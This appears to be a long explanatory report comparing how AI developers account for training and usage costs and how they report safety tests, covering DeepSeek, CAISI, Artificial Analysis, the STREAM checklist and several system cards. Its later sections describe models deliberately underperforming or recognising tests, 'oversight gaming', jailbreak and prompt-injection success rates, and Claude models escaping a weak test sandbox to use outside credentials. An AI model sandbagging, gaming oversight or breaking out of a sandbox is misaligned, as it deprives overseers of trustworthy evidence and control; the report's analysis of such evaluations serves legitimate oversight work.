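DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. It calculated a hypothetical rent of $5.576 million by assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the training would have taken about 57 days. Buying that many chips at an illustrative price of $25,000 each would cost $51 million, but they could later train other models. Rent is therefore a reasonable way to charge one model for its share of the hardware, as long as readers know that the figure is a hypothetical rent.

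The total also depends on the assumed rental price. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used April 2026 rental prices of $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for the H100, the chip the H800 is based on. At those prices, training V3 would cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million. Chip-hours are the better figure to compare because they don't change with rental prices.

DeepSeek wrote that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3, and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure probably excludes abandoned runs too. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, it was probably only a small part of the total cost. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that it excludes staff and hardware purchases.

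The excluded experiments can use more computing time than the training that a developer reports. *DeepLoop* (2026), a research paper on small language models, reports about 3,700 chip-hours for its main experiments and about 7,000 more for exploratory work that it leaves out. That ratio can't be applied to DeepSeek, whose final run was hundreds of times larger, but any developer could publish both figures for its own models.

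The $294,000 figure for R1 covers even less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks it down into 101,000 chip-hours for the experimental forerunner R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 an hour. All of this work started from V3's finished base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly noted that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for that model. The total also omits early experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

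### Why the usual comparison with American models fails

TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares that figure with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training the company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Taken at face value, the two figures make R1 at least 340 times cheaper to train, but they may not cover the same costs. Altman gave no breakdown, and according to Just Security, such statements by chief executives probably include hardware, staff and research. Just Security also wrote in early 2025 that US companies had never disclosed their actual training costs.

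Training cost also depends on when a model was trained. Just Security estimates that better algorithms alone halve it about every eight months, and that the final training run for a model at GPT-4's level would have cost around $3 million by the time V3 appeared. If this rough estimate is right, V3's $5.6 million was in line with the general trend.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B allows a much fairer comparison, because Meta published its chip-hours. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on about the same amount of text. Most of that gap probably comes from the models' design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, and 405 divided by 37 is about 11. Western developers can also build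 models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

The table lists what a developer should publish alongside a training cost, and how the most quoted figures compare.

| Item | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | Altman's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | H800 | H800 | Not stated |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 | Not stated |
| Assumed price per hour | $2 | $2 | Not stated |
| Starting point | New model | V3's base model | Not stated |
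| Stages included | Official training | R1-Zero, data creation, R1 | Not stated |
| Research and experiments | Excluded | Early A100 work excluded | Not stated |
| Staff and hardware purchases | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated |

Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are scarce in both countries. Outsiders can sometimes estimate them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, for example, inferred projects' unpublished chip-hours from their official training scripts and settings. This works for small open projects, but not for closed models or for open-weight models whose developers keep the training code private. Anyone reporting a training cost should also mention any distillation from another company's model.

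### From token prices to the cost of a finished task

Training cost tells a customer very little about what a model will cost to use. Even the price per token is a business decision, and it can be far from the cost of running the model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists two models, K2 Horizon and Command A+, at $0.00, although somebody has to pay for their chips and electricity.

Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing prices, because developers split text into tokens differently. In tests for *Switchcraft* (2026), a system that picks a model for each request, Kimi K2.5 split the same prompts into about as many tokens as OpenAI's models did. A small Qwen model split them into twice as many, so at the same price per token its input would have cost twice as much.

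What the customer needs is the cost per completed task:

cost per completed task = Σ (n_new × p_new + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out) ÷ tasks solved

For each attempt, n_new is the number of new input tokens, n_cached is the number of input tokens the service had already stored, and n_out is the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens. Each p is the price per token of that kind. The sum covers every attempt, including failures, and should include any separate fees for tools such as web search.

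The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used the prices below in a May 2026 comparison.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Suppose each model reads 20,000 new tokens and writes 50,000. V4 Pro costs $0.035 for input and $0.174 for output, or about $0.21 in total. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.015 for input and $0.225 for output, or $0.24 in total. V4 Pro is 13% cheaper, but it loses that advantage if it writes about 18% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

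Cached input matters most for agents, which usually send the whole record of their work back to the model at every step. The lower rows of the next table assume that an agent sends a million input tokens during one task.

| Work done in one attempt | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 new input, 50,000 output | $0.209 | $0.240 |
| The same, but V4 Pro writes 60,000 | $0.244 | $0.240 |
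| 1 million input, none cached, 50,000 output | $1.914 | $0.975 |
| 1 million input, 90% cached, 50,000 output | $0.361 | $0.368 |
| 1 million input, 95% cached, 50,000 output | $0.275 | $0.334 |

V4 Pro costs almost twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini without caching, but 18% less when 95% of the input is cached. This is because DeepSeek charges 1/120 of its uncached price for cached input, while OpenAI charges a tenth. Cost comparisons for this kind of work are therefore hard to interpret unless they give the share of input that was cached.

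These are costs per attempt. If V4 Pro solved 70% of the tasks in the top row and GPT-5.4 mini solved 85%, GPT-5.4 mini would be slightly cheaper per completed task, at $0.28 compared with $0.30. The customer also has to find out which attempts failed, and the time this takes may cost more than the tokens.

### Token efficiency

Models differ greatly in how much they write to reach the same answer. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the actual costs for every pair of models on each set. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more. In a revised version with 12 sets of tasks, the share was 32%.

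In one example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a competition problem about a lottery. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini wrote 12,335. Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.2's, even though GPT-5.2's output price was more than four times as high ($14 against $3 per million tokens). When Chen and colleagues excluded reasoning tokens from the cost calculation, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

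The study's most dramatic result, a 28-fold reversal between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, is less informative because Haiku apparently wasn't using extended reasoning. The study also measured cost separately from accuracy, so a model that quickly gives a wrong answer looks cheap. The Chinese models did well on cost. MiniMax M2.5 was the cheapest model on eight of the nine sets, and Kimi K2.5 cost less than half as much to run as Gemini 3 Flash ($290 against $643), despite a slightly higher list price.

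*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens in runs with reasoning switched on. If a new model reasons with fewer tokens, its price per token can therefore rise much more than the cost of the work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model used about 40% fewer tokens than its predecessor and cost only about 20% more to run through the firm's tests. These figures imply that the price per token roughly doubled.

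The cost ratio between two models also depends on the task and the harness. *DuoCook* (2026) tested models on a cooking game that requires planning and coordination. GPT-6 Astra's list prices were exactly twice those of Claude Opus 5. When the models had a notebook, an episode cost $5.41 with Astra, 17% more than the $4.61 with Opus. In the simplest setup, Astra cost $3.32 and Opus $1.93, a 72% difference.

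*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) is a good example of how to include failures in the cost of a completed task. Moon ran several models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and divided each model's total bill, including wrong answers, by its number of correct answers. A correct answer cost $0.025 with GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved 28 problems, and $0.216 with Claude Fable 5, which solved all 30. Using Fable for the whole set cost $5.78 more than using Terra, or $2.89 for each of the two extra correct answers. With one attempt per problem, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

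Averages can also hide a few very expensive attempts. Half of Fable's attempts cost $0.105 or less, but the most expensive one cost $1.99, almost a third of the total for all 30 problems. Anyone planning a budget needs the range as well as the average.

Moon also found that Claude Sonnet 5 requests that specified "high" effort cost 15% more on average than requests that left the setting out, even though Anthropic's documentation gives "high" as the default. The extra cost is unexplained and brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The test covered one model on one day, and Moon always queued the "high" request first, which might have affected the result. Even so, testers should record exactly what they sent and which settings they left out.

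### CAISI's cost comparisons of DeepSeek

CAISI has published two comparisons of DeepSeek's costs with those of American models, and their results conflict. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. NIST concluded in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable US models, but one pair of models is limited evidence for such a general claim. Because the 35% is an average, DeepSeek may also have been cheaper on some benchmarks.

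In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more. This time it published the range, the token prices and the reason for choosing GPT-5.4 mini. The result is some evidence against the suspicion that a US agency would always find American models cheaper.

The choice of reference model could still bias the result in either direction. CAISI removed US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have looked better against a typical US model than against the most competitive one. However, price per token is a poor guide to the final cost, so the filter may have removed a US model with expensive tokens that would have finished the tasks for less.

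CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps the difficulty equal and stops a model from looking cheap because it gives up early, but it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks, and A solves 80 while B solves 60. A successful attempt costs $0.30 with A and $0.20 with B. A failed attempt costs $0.60 with either, because the model keeps trying until its budget runs out.

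| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost on tasks both solved | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Total cost of all 100 attempts | $36 | $36 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.45 | $0.60 |

B is a third cheaper on the shared tasks but a third more expensive per completed task. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved at least as large a share of the tasks as GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks, so leaving out the failures probably didn't bias the cost comparison in its favor. On the hacking benchmark, each model solved about 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison there covers less than a third of the benchmark.

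CAISI left two other benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because its cost method could not handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. In PortBench, an agent rewrites software in another programming language, so it would have been a useful test of costs in long coding work. CAISI's next report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), has no section on cost.

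### Cost per task in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis covers far more models than CAISI. In June 2026 it began publishing a cost per task, which is the total cost of running its index, including cached input, divided by the number of tasks, solved or not. The July figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
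|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 51 | $0.21 |

Xinhua's statement that Kimi K3 cost a third as much to use as Fable 5 is consistent with the table, where K3's $0.94 is 34% of Fable 5's $2.75. But Fable 5 was the most expensive model listed. K3 was only 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points higher, and GLM-5.2 cost about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Luna for the same score.

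DeepSeek's advantage was much larger. In June, V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99. Even if V4 Pro solved only half as many tasks as GPT-5.5, it would cost about one-twelfth as much per completed task. By August, a newer version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.028 per task, according to a chart that Willison described. Kimi K3 at low effort scored about the same or less and cost ten times as much. The cost gap between these two Chinese models is wider than most of the gaps between Chinese and American models in the table.

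These rankings change quickly. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol made up most of the "Pareto frontier" for cost per task, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Artificial Analysis also revised its cost calculation on 30 July, which raised the figures slightly, and has since replaced many of the tasks in the index. Costs per task from July and November are therefore not comparable.

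### Costs at different hosts

An open-weight model has no single price, because each host sets its own. *DuoCook* ran Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Costs calculated from the list price were too low, because OpenRouter may send a request to a more expensive host. The researchers instead measured the cost of each episode by checking their account balance before and after it, a simple method that more testers could use.

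A host that charges less per attempt can also cost more per completed task if it runs the model badly. Suppose one host charges $0.20 per attempt and the model solves 80% of the tasks there, while another charges $0.17 and the model solves 65%. The cost per completed task is $0.25 at the first host and about $0.26 at the second. Artificial Analysis now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index for hosted models, which should make this problem easier to spot.

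Companies that run a model on their own servers pay for time instead of tokens. At $2.49 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs about $478 a day. That is roughly 10 cents per task for a company that completes 5,000 tasks a day, and 96 cents for one that completes 500. Anyone who claims that an open-weight model is cheap to run should therefore state how busy the server was.

For a hosted model, a useful cost report gives the number of tokens of each kind, the prices on the day of the test and the name of the host. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a physics benchmark, comes close. It averages five runs per problem and lists new input, cached input, reasoning and answer tokens with their prices. For runs with tools, however, it counts reasoning and output tokens only from the final round and counts what the model wrote in earlier rounds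 as input. Input tokens are cheaper, so the reported cost of those runs is probably too low.

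## Reporting safety tests so that outsiders can judge them

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is harder to interpret than a low score on a coding benchmark. A model that fails most questions about making biological weapons may lack the knowledge. But it may also have refused to answer, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt and no tools, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. Only a lack of knowledge would still be reassuring if somebody removed the model's safeguards.

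Developers run three main kinds of safety test. Capability tests measure what harm a model could help cause. Safeguard tests measure how well the model's refusals and filters withstand jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get round them. Behaviour tests examine what the model does on its own initiative, such as ignoring a restriction that stops it from finishing a task. Good results on one kind are weak evidence of good results on the other two. A report on any of these tests should cover the items below.

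| Item | What the developer should state | What readers can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | Who might do what, and which ability of the model would help | Whether the test is relevant |
| Test | Number and type of tasks, grading method, a sample task with an answer | How hard the test is |
| Model version | Whether the tested version is the released one | Whether the result applies to the product |
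| Safeguards | Which were on, and how often the model refused | Whether a low score means inability or refusal |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, budget and any extra training | Whether a determined user could get more out of the model |
| Baselines | Scores of human experts and of other models | What a score of 60% means |
| Threshold | The result that would have changed the conclusion, and when the developer chose it | Whether the developer adjusted the standard afterwards |
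| Testers | Who ran the test, with what access and for how long | How independent and thorough the test was |
| Decision | What the developer did because of the result | Whether the test affected the release |

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. It matters more in safety tests than in ordinary benchmarks, because developers have much less commercial reason to try hard on a weapons test than on a coding test.

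### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned most of these items into a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

Three criteria concern the threat. The developer should describe it (for example, novices with modest resources trying to produce a known pathogen) and explain why the test is a good measure of the help they would need. It should also publish a sample question with an answer, and state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has the ability or lacks it. A test often gives stronger evidence for one of these conclusions than for the other. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the test is easier than real laboratory work, so a score below the 60% that science undergraduates reach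 would practically rule out that the model could give expert-level laboratory advice, but a higher score would be only minor evidence that it could.

Nine criteria cover how the test was built and graded. The developer should report the number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe the graders, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model graded them, the developer should name the model, explain how it worked and say whether anyone compared its grades with a person's.

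Under the three criteria on elicitation, reports should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits. STREAM recommends testing both with and without safeguards. Removing them doesn't always raise the score, because retraining a model not to refuse can also damage its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that an OpenAI model did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them.

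The three criteria for reporting performance are a suitable summary of the scores, the uncertainty along with the number of runs, and results under other test conditions. The best run deserves attention as well as the average, because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

Five criteria deal with baselines. Three apply if human experts took the test, and cover the experts' qualifications, scores and working conditions. The other two apply if no experts took it, in which case the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

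The last five criteria concern interpretation. The developer should:

- state its conclusion and link it to the evidence;
- state which results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether it recorded this in advance;
- predict how much better the model might perform as users find new ways to improve it;
- say how long its staff had to consider the results before release;
- describe any serious disagreement.

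The prediction normally covers three to six months, but 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If users discover a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can still add safeguards. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the longer period would apply to them.

Under STREAM, a grader gives one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly. Information counts only if it is in the model report itself, so readers don't have to search other documents. STREAM grades only the reporting, so an honest account of a badly designed test or a dangerous model could receive full marks. The first version doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which experts attack a model freely, or trials that compare people working with and without AI.

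### How three Western reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The developers had published them before STREAM existed.

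Each test met only some of the criteria that applied to it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The developers had different strengths. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any report, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met and eight were fully met. The total is 23 rather than 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives. A developer could therefore improve its reports a lot by copying its rivals' practices. No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

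Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. Their comparison also has a flaw, because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

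The format also hid progress at OpenAI. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, later evaluated both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI ran the test, but OpenAI could still have helped readers by warning that the easier format might have reached its ceiling.

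Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for facts or plans. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The grading involved judgement. Two analysts assessed most tests separately and resolved disagreements with the third analyst, but only one did the initial assessment of Google's report. They also sent the results to the companies for comment. Three reports from one spring are a small sample. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

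### The risk that detail helps attackers

A sample question could point to the step that matters most in making a weapon, and a full account of elicitation could teach people to get round safeguards. Developers may also regard their testing methods as trade secrets. STREAM therefore lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms in the model report that the omitted material meets the standard.

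A sample question with the pathogen and procedure redacted can still show that the task requires a long laboratory protocol, what equipment it assumes, and how hard it is compared with the other questions. Publishing a single question also creates little risk of contamination.

The objection does not apply to many of the criteria. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the number of questions, the error bars or the graders' qualifications. The objection is stronger for elicitation, where the most important evidence may be the most dangerous to publish, so readers have to rely on the third party.

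Developers and readers also have to agree on who the outside evaluator should be. STREAM gives the UK and US government institutes as examples. Moonshot and Z.ai, which US agencies have accused of distillation, are unlikely to give those agencies their most sensitive tests. A state-backed evaluator in China could take on the role, but many Western readers would distrust it for the same reason that Chinese developers distrust a US agency. One solution is a private evaluator that publishes under its own name. SecureBio has done this for GPT-5.5, publishing the findings from its pre-launch tests separately from OpenAI's.

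### What Western developers publish with a flagship model

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra let readers trace a safety result to a release decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI then said it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. It confirmed that Astra had reached the level in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September. It had also encrypted copies of the model and paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules.

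The card makes clear that OpenAI ran its main refusal and jailbreak tests without the filters used in the product, so the results describe Astra alone. In one jailbreak test, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training. This helps show whether Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only those it was trained on.

The card also has a dated list of changes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original tests. Moonshot gave no such explanation when it revised its Kimi K3 table.

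When a model already resists nearly all attacks, a small rise in that percentage can mean a large drop in successful attacks. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. If attacks were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so OpenAI sensibly runs a separate jailbreak test that counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

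Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 is detailed on biology but leaves the threshold vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from two research exercises, one of them on viruses that infect bacteria. In one exercise 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below its next biology threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it. The participants were also judging for themselves what they could have done without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without it.

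A vague threshold makes disagreements hard to settle. thezvi disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model stays below another threshold, for AI research. The evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up this work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close. If Anthropic had named a figure in advance, readers could compare METR's estimate with it.

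Google describes the model in a short model card and compares it with the company's safety policy in a separate report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that act against their developers' intentions. The *Frontier Safety Framework* defines the capability levels in advance, which is good practice. A reader who opens only the model card could miss much of the evidence. STREAM requires everything to be in one document to prevent this.

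Western developers have also released models with little or no safety reporting. In 2025, Fortune reported that critics called the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Its later system card for GPT-5.4 didn't cover the Pro version. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Reporting once per family saves work, but a version retrained for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the one the developer tested.

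### What Chinese developers publish

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1 and more than ten for Claude Opus 4. The institute, a US non-profit that also grades companies in its AI Safety Index, rated the detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate.

DeepSeek published much more two months later, in the *Nature* paper on R1. The safety section covers public and in-house tests of how the model handles harmful requests, several languages, and jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher when a separate risk-control system checked the conversation. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous plans and that further training could remove its protections.

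The account is candid, but nearly all of it concerns whether R1 refuses. It doesn't report how much the model could help with a biological weapon once its refusals are gone. For open weights, that question matters more than whether the model refuses, because people who run it on their own computers can leave out the risk-control system.

Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unrestricted version on a hacking test, which is closer to what outsiders need. In STREAM's terms, this is a result under alternative conditions. A human baseline and a sample task would make the released model's 81% score much easier to interpret.

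Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing and has promised to release GLM-5.4's weights only after further safety work. The delay is useful because a bad result can keep the weights private only if it comes before they are released. To judge whether two weeks were enough, outsiders would need to know which tests Z.ai ran, what result would have stopped the release, and whether it changed the model before publishing the weights.

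Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without either of the documents where customers usually look for safety results. In this respect, the model was like GPT-4.1 and less transparent at launch than R1.

### Safeguards in the Kimi K3 cyber assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was far behind the leading US models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

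| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Higher |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program (41 tasks) | 0 | Not stated in the text | 20 on average |
| Simulated company network, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The figures therefore reflect what each model can do when nothing blocks it. This is the right way to compare underlying ability, because refusals alone might have put the US models below K3 if their safeguards had been on.

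The assessment is less informative about what an ordinary user can get from the models. K3's results are a fairly good guide to this, because its safeguards allowed the work and anyone can now run the weights. For the US models, the institutes published no results with safeguards on, so a US model may be better at hacking in the laboratory and still be less useful to a criminal with only a normal account. Someone could use this assessment to defend the claim that US models are more dangerous or the claim that K3 is, depending on whether they mean the underlying model or the public product.

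The institutes' chart of overall cyber ability also makes the evidence for K3 look stronger than it is. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they placed it on the chart using only ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. They placed the other models using more tasks from more areas of hacking. The institutes disclose this and give K3 a wider confidence interval, but that interval accounts only for chance variation and can't show how K3 would have done on the kinds of task it never attempted.

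The gap between K3 and the US models is still convincing. K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below about 7%, whereas the best US models succeeded in nearly half of their attempts. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is much less certain, because the standard error of that difference could be as large as 10 points. K3 also got further through the simulated network, which is some separate evidence that it is ahead of GLM-5.2.

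K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. Even a complete success therefore shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it is inside.

### Concordia AI's combined risk score

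Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, tracks many Chinese and Western models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. In each area, Concordia gives a model one score for its abilities and another for its safety, based on measures such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and combines the two into a risk index.

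The separate scores are more useful than the index when some of the models have open weights. For example, a simple index might multiply a model's ability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. If Model A has an ability score of 80 and answers 10% of these requests, its index is 8. If Model B has an ability score of 40 and answers 40%, its index is 16, so B appears twice as risky. But if both models have open weights and somebody removes their safeguards, A becomes twice as dangerous as B. The ability score is therefore the better starting point for assessing open-weight models. For a closed model, the safety score deserves more emphasis, provided that the tests ran on the product with its filters on.

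### Tests of political content

CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with US models also covered political content and security. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models.

The test included US models as a control group, but the testers did not ask them equivalent questions about misleading narratives that favour the US government. The result supports the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat more Chinese government narratives than the US models do, as expected given that Chinese rules restrict political content. It doesn't show which country's models are more politically biased overall. Testing that would require matched questions about both governments, in both languages, with graders from more than one country.

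NIST's announcement also gives a ratio without the underlying rates. A fourfold difference could mean 4% of answers against 1%, or 80% against 20%. A company choosing a model for customer service would react very differently to those two results. The tester's interests matter too. In the same announcement, the US Commerce Secretary used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

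The security results are easier to use. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* that R1 is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which makes the direction of this result credible. The announcement doesn't specify whether the US models had extra filters. If they did, the test may have compared filtered US models with an unfiltered DeepSeek model.

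### Models that recognise a test

Behaviour tests are meant to show how a model acts in real use, but a model that recognises it is being tested may act differently. In June 2026, Neo Research put the rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, at about 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 60% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures show that Claude Opus 4.5's good behaviour in tests is less reliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than a reader of its scores would assume. The problem affects both Chinese and Western models. The figures don't rank the models by honesty or safety, because a model can recognise a test and still behave normally, and a low rate can mean either that the model recognised fewer tests or that it recognised them without writing that down.

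OpenAI's Astra card distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Metagaming is reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the work. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. If a report gives both rates, readers can see how often this reasoning occurred and how often it probably spoiled a result.

Anthropic put its latest Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall is too large to be due to chance. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they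 were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by reporting separate results for scenarios in which the model voices suspicion and those in which it doesn't. Suppose a model voices suspicion in half of the scenarios and breaks out in 1% of those, but in 5% of the others. The average is 3%, but the 5% is probably the better guide to real use. This method would still miss any suspicion the model doesn't voice.

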